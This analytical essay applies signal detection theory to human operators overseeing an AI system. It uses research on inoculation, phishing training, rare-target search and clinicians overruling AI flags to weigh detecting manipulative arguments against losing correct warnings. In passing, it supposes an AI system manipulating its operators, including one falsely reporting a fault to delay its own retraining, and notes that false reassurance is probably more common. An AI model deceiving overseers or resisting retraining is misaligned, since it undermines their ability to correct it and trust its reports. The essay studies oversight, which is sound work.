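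The two averages can also move by different amounts. If the course raised the manipulative average by 0.5 and the honest one by 0.3, d′ would increase from 1 to 1.2. The engineer would then reject 84% of manipulative arguments, but also 42% of honest ones, up from 31%. A course can therefore improve discrimination and still cause more warnings to be lost, so an increase in d′ alone does not show that the course is safe.

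Seabrooke and colleagues suggest why *Bad News* might have this kind of effect. The game teaches players little about how to recognise true news, and the techniques it covers also appear in good journalism. For example, reputable newspapers covered COVID-19 in a highly polarised way. People can also often tell true headlines from false ones while believing that they are guessing, so explicit rules may add little. A rule like "distrust urgency" is even riskier for operators, since a message about a fault in tomorrow's release ought to be urgent.

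### Warnings about AI and instructions to distrust it

A course that teaches people not to trust an AI system may give only a general warning and teach no techniques. *Echoes of Doubt* (Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, 2025) is the nearest test of such a warning, an experiment with 897 Canadian adults. One group watched a two-minute video about how people can use ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney to produce political disinformation, using the example of a fake story about Vladimir Putin's conviction for war crimes. Another group watched a similar video about making art, and a third watched nothing. Everyone then judged whether the events in eight news items, four real and four AI-generated, had happened.

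The disinformation video raised the odds of calling an item false by 16% compared with no video, which is just under four percentage points for someone who starts at 50%. The effect applied to real items as well as fake ones. Average d′ was 0.12 without a video and 0.14 after the disinformation video, so people in both groups could barely tell real items from fake ones. Many viewers wrote that the video scared them and that they no longer knew what to believe.

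The evidence for a lower threshold is weaker than it looks from the 16%. When the researchers calculated c for each person, the average fell as expected, from −0.07 to −0.22, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Eight items give a very noisy estimate of one person's c, which may be why the test on individual answers detected a change and the test on c didn't. The group that watched the art video fell in between and did not differ reliably from either of the others.

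The video gave no advice on how to recognise a fake, so there was little reason to expect better discrimination. A course that only tells operators that their AI system may be manipulating them has the same weakness. However, operators have more information than a headline and a picture, and a warning might prompt them to look for gaps in an argument and compare it with what they know about the code.

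Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested an instruction to distrust one particular system. In four small experiments with 131 people in total, participants first sorted images without help, either into two types of geometric shape or into real and AI-generated pictures. In a second session, they had advice supposedly from an AI system. The advice was right about 90% of the time at first, fell in stages to 45%, and then recovered. In one condition, the researchers described the system in ordinary terms. In the other, they also told participants that its errors could be obvious to humans, that human intuition was a useful guide to less obvious ones, and that they should remain cautious.

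| | Ordinary description | Instruction to be cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice rejected | 54.0% | 55.8% |
| Correct advice rejected | 14.1% | 14.9% |
| d′ | 1.17 | 1.19 |
| c | +0.49 | +0.45 |

These rates, which pool all the participants' decisions, are almost identical. In the researchers' analysis, which also accounted for how well each person had sorted the images alone, cautious participants gained slightly less from correct advice, a statistically credible difference. They may also have suffered slightly less from wrong advice, but that difference could have been zero. According to the abstract, the instruction worsened performance, but the discussion describes no overall change, with a small tendency for the worse. Only one of the four experiments showed a benefit.

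Like operators, participants in this experiment dealt with the same system many times, in this case 216. But the advice was only a label, with no argument to examine, and the instruction to be careful was mild. Participants heard it at the start, along with encouragement to use the advice. A long course that described AI systems as likely manipulators might have a much larger effect. Still, the result counts against the hope that asking people to be careful will make them reject the advice they should reject.

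### Phishing training

In phishing emails, attackers pose as a trusted sender to steal passwords or money. Training against phishing is in some ways closer to an operator's situation, because employees receive the emails during ordinary work and a mistake can harm their employer.

Canfield, Fischhoff and Davis (2016), in *Quantifying Phishing Susceptibility for Detection and Behavior Decisions*, applied signal detection theory to phishing. They gave people a mixture of phishing and legitimate emails. In one task, people decided whether each email was phishing, and in another, they decided what to do with it. People behaved cautiously, but their limited ability to detect phishing still left them vulnerable. Their performance differed between the two tasks.

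The study did not test a training course. The best evidence for the size of the effect in a real workplace comes from *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025). Over eight months, the researchers sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of a large healthcare organisation. Some employees who fell for a message received training on the spot, and others, chosen at random, did not. Trained employees failed later tests only about 1.7 percentage points less often, and most spent very little time on the training material. How recently employees had completed their compulsory annual security course made no significant difference.

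Even this small benefit may come from a lower threshold rather than better discrimination. The campaigns sent only phishing emails, so they measured misses but not how many legitimate emails employees rejected. If failures fell from 10% to 8.3%, for example, lowering the threshold by a tenth of a standard deviation would fully account for the change. At a d′ of 1, the same shift would raise the share of legitimate emails rejected from about 61% to 65%. The failure rates are also an imperfect measure of detection, because an employee who never opened a message passed the test.

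The results may be too pessimistic for operators in one respect. Phishing interrupts hospital staff's other work, while reviewing an AI system's output may be an operator's main task, so an operator might give a course more than a minute of attention. But a phishing email often has a definite flaw, such as a false address, and an employee who finds it can be nearly certain the email is fake. A manipulative argument from a company's own AI system comes from the expected sender and may contain no false statement.

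### The mix of training items

Courses on manipulation naturally contain many examples of it, and so do the experiments on *Bad News*. Graham and colleagues repeated an experiment that originally used 18 false posts and three true ones. Their version used 24 false posts and eight true ones, and each test in the Indian study used six false headlines and two true ones, so three-quarters of the items in both studies were false.

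People who learn from such a mix may come to expect it elsewhere. Suppose an operator with a d′ of 1 wants to be right as often as possible. If half of the items are manipulative, the best threshold is at the midpoint, and the operator rejects 31% of honest arguments. If three-quarters are manipulative, the best threshold falls to −0.60, and the operator rejects 73% of them. The lower threshold suits the course, but it would perform very badly at work if only 1% of the arguments there are manipulative.

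People who received no training show signs of such a response. In Graham and colleagues' experiment, participants leaned towards distrust before they played anything, which the researchers say may have been justified because most of the posts were false. Those who then played Tetris became slightly more distrustful in the second round, though repetition or boredom might also explain this. The mix of test items can't explain why *Bad News* had a larger effect than Tetris, since both groups rated the same kinds of posts, but *Bad News* itself exposes players to much more misinformation.

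Having few honest items also makes the results unreliable. With six false headlines and two true ones, and a threshold near the midpoint, about three-quarters of the random error in an estimate of d′ comes from the two true headlines. If one of them is unusually easy or hard, the experiment may seem to show a gain or a loss. This could explain some of the variation between studies of the same game, as Seabrooke and colleagues suggest.

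A realistic mix would be impractical for teaching, because at a base rate of 1%, a course with 200 examples would contain only two manipulative ones. Telling people who train on a balanced set that manipulation is much rarer at work may not be enough. In the phishing experiments by Canfield, Fischhoff and Davis, telling people the share of phishing emails made little difference to their performance. Operators may also need practice with long runs of honest arguments.

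The kinds of manipulation in the course also matter. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, training that focused on accuracy made people slightly better at recognising false statements in favour of delaying climate action. It did not help with false statements in favour of acting or with true statements of either kind. A course might likewise affect only the messages that resemble its examples. If most of its manipulative examples are alarms, operators could become more suspicious of warnings but no better at catching false reassurance, which is probably more common in current systems. The course should therefore include honest and manipulative versions of each type of message.

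### From headlines to an operator's work

Operators know their subject better than people who rate headlines online. This should help them judge whether a fault exists, but the evidence on experts gives little reason to think it helps them detect manipulation. Their knowledge might also limit the harm from a general warning about manipulation, because an engineer who recognises a real fault can act on it even after a course has made the message look suspicious. The warnings most at risk of being dismissed are about faults the engineer didn't know about and can't easily recognise.

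Operators also see the same system every day, so they can learn its normal style and may notice when it starts to argue differently. People in the headline experiments have no chance to do this, because they judge unrelated headlines in a single session. Daily contact could also change operators' threshold after the course ends. The experiments mostly test people immediately after training, so they are a poor guide to how operators will behave months later.

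Training might improve discrimination more for arguments than for headlines, because arguments give people more to examine. A trained operator could notice that a message cites one failed test and leaves out the repeat runs that passed. But people in experiments usually know they are supposed to judge each item. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, point out that inoculation clearly helps people recognise manipulation techniques when asked to, but that it is uncertain whether they spot them unprompted. An engineer with a release due the next day may be thinking about the fault rather than the message's rhetoric. Alerts during a conversation might help with that, but they are a different kind of aid from a course.

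Whether extra suspicion does harm also depends on how suspicious the operator already is. Pfänder and Altay report that in 203 of 303 comparisons, people made more errors on true news than on false news. In those comparisons people were already too sceptical, and training that added suspicion would make this worse. Shoppers who used the AI assistant in the bookshop experiment were much too trusting. If operators resemble the shoppers, some blanket distrust could be useful. In the earlier example with 1,000 arguments, where each miss loses 100 hours, lowering the threshold from 1.5 to 1.4 would reduce the total loss from 758 hours to 735. For warnings, where a false alarm caused ten times the loss and the best threshold was about 2.8, the same change would increase the total loss.

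A company could find out which case applies to its own staff by randomly assigning operators to take the course now or later, and testing both groups on the same unfamiliar arguments. Half the arguments would be honest and half manipulative, and the honest ones would include some correct warnings. If each operator judged 20 of each kind and had a d′ of about 1, roughly 70 operators per group would usually be enough to detect a change of 0.2 in d′ or 0.1 in c. Differences in skill between operators would raise that number, but testing everyone before the course as well would lower it. Few companies have 140 people who oversee the same AI system, so several companies might have to run the test together.

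## How the threshold drifts in daily work

The suspicion threshold an operator learns in a course may not last long. Manipulative arguments are much rarer at work than in a course, nobody marks the operator's answers, and some honest warnings turn out to be wrong. Psychologists have studied four processes that could move the threshold under these conditions. One makes people accept more, and the other three make them reject more. Most of the experiments used pictures or simple predictions instead of arguments, so they are a better guide to the direction of the drift than to its size.

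### Missing what is rare

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for a tool in pictures made of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the pictures did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items, some of which hardly ever appeared. The nearest evidence on AI output comes from deepfakes, which are videos faked with AI. In *Artifact magnification on deepfake videos increases human detection and subjective confidence*, Josephs, Fosco and Oliva (2023) had two groups of 180 people judge videos of faces. Half of the videos were fake for one group, and a fifth were fake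 for the other.

| Task | Misses when targets were more common | Misses when targets were rarer |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a tool in a picture (Wolfe and colleagues) | 7% (in 50% of pictures) | 30% (in 1% of pictures) |
| Recognising deepfakes (Josephs and colleagues) | 27% (50% of videos) | 45% (20% of videos) |
| Spotting illegal items in a game (Association for Psychological Science) | 8% (items appearing more than 1% of the time) | 73% (items appearing less than 0.15% of the time) |

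The effect also occurs with written messages. Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, simulated an office job in which participants handled 300 emails. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails (3, 15 or 60 attacks). Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. They call this a "prevalence paradox": as automatic filters remove more attacks, people get worse at catching the rest.

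A safer AI model could also raise the miss rate by making manipulative arguments rarer. In the earlier example, switching to a safer model cut the number of manipulative arguments the operator accepted from 30 to 14 per 10,000, assuming a constant miss rate of 30%. If rarity raised that rate to 45%, the operator would accept 21, a smaller improvement.

The low-prevalence effect is mostly a change in threshold. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people's bias shifted towards "no target" by an average of 1.80 standard deviations of their scores, while discrimination did not change reliably. Professional radiologists and baggage screeners did not differ reliably from novices. The average shift of 1.80 is probably too high, because smaller studies tended to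 report larger shifts.

Raising the threshold can be correct, because the best threshold also rises when manipulation becomes rarer. In the deepfake experiment, participants raised theirs by about half a standard deviation, but being right as often as possible would have required a rise of about 1.1. The shift does harm where a miss is much worse than a false alarm, as in baggage screening. Some upward drift would be welcome for an operator whose course produced too much suspicion.

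Other misses come from inattention, which is harder to defend. People who rarely find a target also stop searching sooner. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) traces many misses to hasty answers that people correct if given the chance. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most misses to wandering attention. An operator who has accepted hundreds of honest arguments may start to skim them. A lower threshold would then help little, because the operator would not have read the suspicious part of the message.

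### Seeing more of what is rare

Rarity can also push people the other way. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each one was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue dots rarer for some participants, who then began to call dots blue that they had not called blue before. Telling participants that blue dots would definitely become rarer made no difference, nor did paying them to keep their standard constant.

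Another of their experiments comes closer to an operator's work. Participants played members of an ethics board and decided whether to allow each of 240 proposed scientific studies. After the first 96, one group saw fewer unethical proposals. That group then rejected more of the ethically ambiguous proposals than it had at the start, while a second group, whose mix of proposals stayed the same, did not.

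Operators could go through the same change when they move from a course to their job. Suppose that half of the arguments in the course are manipulative, and an operator with a d′ of 1 and a threshold at the midpoint rejects half of them all. At work, where 1% are manipulative, the operator would reject 31% with the same threshold. If the operator mistook this drop for a sign of becoming lax, and lowered the threshold until they again rejected half of all arguments, they would reject about 50% of the honest ones. The shifts in the experiments were not necessarily this large, but the direction would be the same.

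*Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) offers an explanation for the two opposite effects. In the main experiment, the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10%. Each participant did the task once with feedback after every answer and once without it. As blue dots became rare, people called fewer dots blue when they got feedback and more when they didn't. Their discrimination hardly changed in either case.

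The researchers suggest that people without feedback notice how seldom they now answer "blue" and suspect that they have become too reluctant to say it. People with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are now false alarms, because most dots are not blue, so they say "blue" less. Feedback can have a lasting effect. When Lyu and colleagues repeated the experiment with shapes, people who had done the feedback version first did not widen their concept in the version without feedback.

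Concept change seems less robust in practical tasks. Caruso and colleagues cite experiments on detecting road hazards and cancerous blood cells in which withholding feedback removed the usual shift towards answering "no target" but did not reliably reverse it. Lyu and colleagues report the same for fingerprint examiners. In ordinary visual search without feedback, people still become more reluctant to report rare targets, though less than they do with feedback.

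The direction of an operator's drift probably depends on the kind of message. Operators seldom learn straight away whether an argument was manipulative, and manipulation has no sharp boundary. Both conditions make operators more likely to widen their concept of manipulation, so an urgent but honest warning might look more suspicious a month after the course than it did during it. An invented log entry buried in a long report is more like the tool in the cluttered picture, and operators will probably overlook it more often as such entries become rarer. The same operator could therefore reject more borderline honest messages while missing more concealed manipulation, which would lower the d′ measured in tests.

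### Rejections that nobody checks

Events often show whether an argument was sound if the operator accepts it, but usually not if the operator rejects it, because then nobody acts on it. Similarly, a manager who turns down a job applicant never sees how well that person would have worked.

Elwin, Juslin and colleagues (2007), in *Constructivist Coding*, studied this kind of selective feedback. According to Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *Effect of Conditional Feedback on Learning*, they asked 64 people to pick profitable companies using four pieces of information about each. Half the companies were profitable. During training, one group learned the result for every company, while the other learned it only for the companies they had picked. In a later test without feedback, the first group picked 52% of the companies and the second picked 33%.

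Elwin and colleagues propose that people fill in missing results with what they expected, so someone who passes over a company remembers it as unprofitable. Three further experiments in *What is coded into memory in the absence of outcome feedback?* (2010) support this explanation.

Suppose an operator receives 1,000 arguments, of which 10 are manipulative, and rejects 7 of the manipulative ones and 297 of the 990 honest ones. Suppose also that every manipulative argument the operator accepts comes to light later. The operator counts all 304 rejections as manipulation caught.

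| | What happened | What the operator believes |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative arguments received | 10 | 307 |
| Honest arguments received | 990 | 693 |
| Hit rate | 70% | 99% |
| False-alarm rate | 30% | 0% |

The operator counts an argument as honest only after accepting it, so the believed false-alarm rate stays at zero no matter how many more arguments arrive. This false belief can also make more suspicion seem justified. If d′ is 1 and a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold is 0.49 for the true base rate, but −3.3 for the base rate of almost 31% that the operator believes in. At −3.3, the operator would reject practically everything.

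Ghaffarzadegan simulated how people adjust a threshold after each mistake they notice. When people learn whether each decision was right, the two kinds of mistake move the threshold in opposite directions, and it settles near the best position. If people assume that every rejection was correct, only mistaken acceptances move the threshold, always towards more rejection. For the operator in the example, this drift would be slow, because only three arguments in 1,000 would cause it. It would be faster if the operator also blamed manipulation whenever an honest argument turned out to be wrong.

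Selective feedback does not always have this result. *Learning to Make Selection and Detection Decisions* (Stewart, Mumpower and Holzworth, 2012) found that it made people accept fewer cases when 50% or 80% of the cases were good, but not when 20% were. The 80% condition is closest to an operator's situation, since honest arguments probably far outnumber manipulative ones at work. Elwin and colleagues also found that selective feedback did not impair overall performance. A moderate shift in threshold may reduce overall accuracy only a little, but it can still do a lot of harm when it affects warnings.

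Judgements of other people's honesty show a similar pattern. In *Why So Cynical?*, participants watched short videos of strangers and decided whether to trust each one in a game played for money. They greatly underestimated how many were trustworthy. Participants who were told whether each stranger was trustworthy became less cynical than those who were told only about the strangers they had trusted.

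Operators sometimes find out whether a rejected warning was correct. If the engineer dismisses the message about the double charge and the release goes ahead, customers will complain. But suppose one honest warning in ten is correct and the operator rejects 300 honest warnings. In 270 cases no fault appears, and each seems to confirm that the operator was right to be suspicious. The other 30 can correct that impression only if the fault is discovered and someone connects it with the warning.

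### Warnings that come to nothing

An operator who has stopped several releases because of AI warnings, and found no fault each time, may start ignoring them. Alarm researchers call this response to false alerts the "cry wolf" effect. The operator may conclude that the source is unreliable without thinking it manipulative, but the effect on the next correct warning is the same as if the operator had lowered the suspicion threshold for warnings.

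*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) distinguishes two ways of depending on an alarm. Compliance means acting when it sounds, and reliance means assuming that all is well when it is silent. False alerts reduce compliance, and missed dangers reduce reliance. The paper cites two experimental studies that tend to support this. An operator could therefore come to doubt an AI system's warnings but still assume that all is well when it gives none, which would be bad if the system often reports success too readily.

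The best-known evidence against the effect comes from air traffic control, where an alarm sounds if two aircraft seem likely to pass too close to each other. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 495 of these alerts, 45% of which were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that they ignored true ones or reacted to them later. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alarm sounded.

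This finding may not carry over to AI warnings. Controllers watch the aircraft themselves, so they can judge an alert against what they already know. They complied less with the alarm when a conflict was hard to visualise, and many of the most valuable AI warnings concern faults that the operator can't easily see. The finding also comes from a setting where more than half of the alerts were true, whereas *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) covers a West African system in which experts judged 313 of 315 alerts false. The paper warns that controllers may start to disregard alerts when false ones are frequent, but with only two true alerts in 11 months, there would be few chances to observe whether they did.

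The cry-wolf effect can also make operators more trusting. If a company adds an automatic monitor to flag manipulative messages and most of its flags are wrong, operators may learn to ignore them and accept the flagged messages.

### Drills

A company can counter lapses in attention by sending simulated attacks. Many countries require something similar at airports, where software adds fake weapons to X-ray images of real luggage. A screener who spots one learns immediately that it was a test, and in the United States a poor monthly score leads to remedial training.

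In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested whether adding test displays helps people find rare targets. Students looked for a letter T among L-like shapes in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. Adding 50 test displays, each with a T and followed by feedback, raised the share to 25%. Students then found more of the Ts in the original 250 displays, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. A later experiment suggested that the benefit came from making targets seem more common, not from the feedback.

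Operators are unlikely to get this benefit without raising more false alarms. A T is easy to recognise once someone looks at it, so students could become more alert without mistaking other shapes for it. Honest and manipulative arguments are much harder to tell apart. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that in an experiment on simulated baggage screening, people given bursts of frequent targets with feedback found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms.

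Suppose drills lower an operator's threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 and leave d′ at 1. Out of 10,000 real arguments, 100 of them manipulative, the operator will catch about 7 additional manipulative ones and reject about 730 additional honest ones. Even before counting the time they take, the drills are worth it only if a miss is more than about 109 times as bad as a false alarm.

The content of the drills matters too. When Becker and colleagues had students look for two different letters, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the tests. As with courses, drills consisting only of fake emergencies might therefore do little to help operators catch false reassurance. Operators who know about the drills might also dismiss a real warning as another test.

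Honest test messages would reduce these problems. An operator who rejects one can learn of the mistake at once, feedback that daily work doesn't provide. Lyu and colleagues suggest adding cases with known answers to medical experts' work for a similar purpose, but note that nobody knows how occasional feedback affects the threshold. A second reader is another remedy for misses. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, adding test cases did not improve detection beyond what a second reader achieved.

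### Records that would reveal drift

At a low base rate, the share of all arguments that an operator rejects is almost the same as the false-alarm rate, so it is an easily measured indicator of drift. With a d′ of 1 and a base rate of 1%, a fall in the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 would raise the overall rejection rate from 31% to 39%. But the rate could rise just as much if an update made the AI system's honest messages sound more urgent, and an operator can learn almost nothing about misses from it.

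The company can separate these explanations by using test arguments already known to be honest or manipulative. It would mix them into ordinary work, keep their difficulty constant from month to month, and calculate d′ and c from the operators' decisions. The honest arguments would include both warnings and reassurance, since the threshold may differ between them.

| Change in the test results | Likely cause |
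|---|---|
| Operators reject fewer arguments of both kinds | Manipulation has come to seem rare |
| Operators reject more arguments of both kinds, especially borderline ones | Their concept of manipulation has widened, or nobody has corrected their false alarms |
| Operators reject more honest warnings but no more honest reassurance | Earlier warnings came to nothing |
| Operators decide faster and miss even obvious manipulation | Their attention has lapsed |

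These patterns are only clues, and one operator's results will be too noisy to show them quickly. With 20 honest and 20 manipulative tests a month and a d′ of about 1, the standard error of an operator's c is about 0.2, as large as the shift in the example. Pooling ten operators reduces it to about 0.07. A change of 0.2 between two months would then be a little over twice the standard error of that change. Running too many tests may also cause the drift a company is trying to measure, because the tests make manipulation look more common.

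Reviewing old rejections avoids that problem. Every month, someone with enough time could investigate a random sample of real arguments that operators rejected, and some they accepted, without knowing which were which. The reviewer should also record which wrongly rejected arguments were warnings and whether the fault each described existed. They should return to unresolved cases a few months later, when a fault may have appeared.

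## How many correct warnings are lost

Whether a course or daily work has made operators more suspicious, multiplying three numbers gives an estimate of how many correct warnings they lose:

lost warnings = honest arguments × share of these that are correct warnings × false-alarm rate for warnings

The operator in the running example has a d′ of 1 and receives 1,000 arguments, 10 of them manipulative. Suppose 5% of the 990 honest arguments, or about 50, are correct warnings. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold is 0.49. At that threshold the operator rejects 31% of honest arguments and so loses about 15 of the 50 warnings. If a course lowers the threshold by half a standard deviation, the false-alarm rate rises to 50% and the operator loses about 25.

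In return, the operator catches only 1.5 more manipulative arguments, so about six more correct warnings are lost for each additional manipulative argument caught. The operator also rejects about 180 more honest arguments that were not correct warnings. Even if those rejections did no harm, the course is worthwhile overall only if accepting a manipulative argument is more than six times as bad as ignoring a correct warning.

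### Which inputs matter most

These inputs are illustrative. Nobody seems to have measured what share of an AI system's arguments are correct warnings, and the share must differ greatly between a mature payments system and a prototype. The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the example | Warnings lost before the course | Warnings lost after it | Extra manipulative arguments caught | Extra warnings lost per extra catch |
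|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 25 | 1.5 | 6 |
| Correct warnings are 0.5% of honest arguments | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Correct warnings are 20% of honest arguments | 62 | 100 | 1.5 | 26 |
| Base rate of 0.1% | 16 | 25 | 0.15 | 64 |
| Base rate of 10% | 14 | 23 | 15 | 0.6 |
| d′ of 0.2 | 24 | 33 | 1.8 | 5 |
| d′ of 2 | 8 | 15 | 0.9 | 8 |
| Course lowers the threshold by 0.1 | 15 | 17 | 0.3 | 5 |
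| Course lowers the threshold by 1.0 | 15 | 34 | 2.4 | 8 |

(The rows for d′ start from the best threshold for that d′. The others start from 0.49.)

The share of correct warnings has the largest effect on how many the operator loses. The base rate hardly affects that number if the threshold is fixed, but it determines how many extra manipulative arguments the operator catches. The last column, extra losses per extra catch, depends almost entirely on the ratio of correct warnings to manipulative arguments. That ratio is five in the original example, and in every row the extra losses per extra catch are between 1 and 1.7 times the ratio. A company can therefore judge the tradeoff fairly well without knowing its operators' d′ or the exact effect of its course, provided it has some idea whether correct warnings outnumber manipulative arguments.

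The base rate matters much more if operators adjust their threshold to it. At a base rate of 0.1%, the best threshold for arguments in general is 2.8, and an operator using it would lose practically no correct warnings. At 10%, the best threshold is −1.9, and the operator would lose 44 out of 45.

### Why warnings attract extra suspicion

The formula needs the false-alarm rate for warnings, which may well be higher than the rate for honest arguments in general. One reason is myside bias, since a warning usually contradicts somebody's plan. Gawronski, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem*, treat this bias as separate from both discrimination and the overall threshold, so an operator who discriminates well and sets a good threshold can still reject too many warnings. Their research is about misinformation, though, and commitment to a release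 date may bias people more or less than an opinion does.

Accepting a warning may also mean losing a day and having an awkward conversation with a manager, while accepting an "all clear" takes no effort. These consequences are a good reason to want strong evidence that the fault exists, but they aren't evidence that the message is manipulative. Still, someone who wants to avoid them may be glad of a reason to distrust the message.

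Even a carefully written warning about tomorrow's release will contain some of the urgency and talk of harm that a course may list as signs of manipulation.

Finally, a manipulator and an honest system may send the same warning. A system trying to delay its own retraining might report a fault in the new training data, and so might an honest system that had found one. An operator who asks only whether a manipulator could have written the message will reject both reports, since a manipulator could have written almost anything. A better test compares how often manipulators and honest systems send such messages. In current systems, false reassurance is probably more common than false warnings.

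Suppose these features together make honest warnings look half a standard deviation more manipulative than other honest arguments. The operator then loses 25 of the 50 correct warnings before the course, and 34 after a course that lowers the threshold by 0.5. The problem would be hard to see in the overall false-alarm rate, which before the course would be 32% instead of 31%, because correct warnings are such a small part of what the operator reads.

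### Accusations and harsh grades

Experiments on people rejecting correct AI warnings have mostly used AI systems that participants thought might be mistaken, not manipulative. The results therefore give an idea of how many correct warnings people reject before anyone teaches them to suspect manipulation.

In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, 373 participants each judged ten personal accounts of events such as a car accident or a missed deadline at work. Each account came with a verdict from a supposed AI lie detector, which participants knew to be right either 89% or 54% of the time. Participants and the AI system both rated accounts from 0 (certainly a lie) to 100 (certainly true). When the AI system called an account a lie, participants' ratings were on average 19.4 points closer to "true" than its rating. When it called an account true, their ratings were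 only 5.3 points closer to "lie". Participants' ratings differed more from the AI system's when its accusations were more confident.

"Reject" is a strong word for this, because on average participants softened the accusations rather than reversing them. The accusations averaged about 25 on the scale, so participants' judgements of the same accounts averaged about 44, still slightly on the side of lying. The effect of confidence is also partly arithmetic, because someone who always answered near the middle of the scale would differ most from the most confident verdicts.

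Still, the departures reduced performance. The area under the ROC curve was 0.90 for the accurate AI system alone and 0.76 for the people who used it. If the bell curves have equal widths, d′ fell from about 1.8 to 1.0. The inaccurate system was already close to chance at 0.54, and the people who used it did about as well, at 0.57.

Participants who thought they were better than the AI system departed further from its judgments. The paper also suggests that people are reluctant to accuse someone of lying. That reluctance may not apply to a warning about software, unless the warning blames a colleague's work.

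The experiment had no group that saw the same verdicts from a human expert, so it can't show whether people resisted the accusations because they came from an AI system. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) varied the source and found something close to the opposite. In that study, 1,339 Greek teachers saw a pupil's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. A checklist showed which of the five answers were correct, so the fair mark was easy to work out. It was 8 for some teachers, making the suggestion too harsh, and 2 for others, making it too lenient. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the suggested mark, and others read that an algorithm had.

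When the mark was too harsh, teachers who thought a colleague had given it chose final marks that were 1.39 points from the fair mark on average. The AI label increased this gap by 0.30 points, or 22%, after adjustment for differences between the teachers. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no reliable difference. Teachers therefore corrected unfair criticism less when they believed it came from an AI system. If operators react the same way, they may dismiss fewer correct AI warnings than the lie-detection experiment suggests, and accept more false ones.

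But every suggested mark in this experiment was wrong, so it measured how many errors teachers let through. It could not measure how often they would have overruled a correct harsh mark, which would be the equivalent of a lost warning. Teachers also gave up nothing by accepting the mark, whereas operators who act on a warning have to change their own plans. The reason for the effect is uncertain too. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of it to teachers regarding a harsh algorithm as competent, yet teachers rated the human grader's ability higher than the algorithm's in both versions.

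### Correct alerts that clinicians overruled

Medicine has better counts because doctors often find out later who was right. In British breast screening, two people normally read each mammogram, and a further reading, called arbitration, settles disagreements. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that replaced the second reader with Google software on mammograms, several years old, from 45,602 women. Pairs drawn from 22 readers then arbitrated, without affecting anyone's care. The researchers already knew which women had cancer or developed it within 39 months.

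The readers overruled the software in 93 cases where it had correctly flagged a woman with cancer. The original screening had found 13 of these cancers. Another 28 were found between screenings, when women developed symptoms, and 52 at the next screening about three years later. The readers also overruled 2,307 of the software's 3,124 false flags, or 74%, which spared those women needless tests.

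The good discrimination in these figures is limited to cancers found at the original screening. The paper's detection rates imply that the software had flagged about 330 of these cancers and about 105 of those found later. Readers rejected 4% of the first group and 76% of the second. The second rate is about the same as for false flags, so the readers' d′ for the later cancers was close to zero. These rejections removed most of the software's advantage over a second human reader. Before arbitration, the readings that included the software had caught 32% of the cancers that later caused symptoms, compared with 15% for two human readers. After arbitration, the figures were 9% and 6%.

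Some of the 93 warnings were only partly correct. In 36 of the 84 cases where the researchers knew the tumour's location, the software correctly flagged a woman with cancer but marked only the wrong place. A reader who looked at the marked spot, saw healthy tissue and overruled the flag was reasoning well. Readers may also have had good reason to doubt the flag in the many cases with earlier mammograms, because they could see that nothing had changed, and the software did not use earlier images.

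Other screening studies suggest that radiologists hold AI flags to a stricter standard, but they don't show how many correct flags are lost. In a Swedish trial of 54,991 women, a panel of radiologists recalled 4.6% of the women flagged only by the software and 14.2% of those flagged by only one radiologist, according to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* Among the women recalled, 22% of the first group and 3.4% of the second had cancer. Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling* takes this as a sign that doctors trust the software less. That explanation is plausible, but a panel that recalls only the clearest AI flags will find cancer in many of those women whether or not it wrongly dismissed others. Counting the lost warnings would require following the women who were not recalled. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence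 integration into breast cancer screening* also leaves that number unknown. Its readers recalled 55 of 1,345 women whom the software had flagged for an additional check and found 11 cancers.

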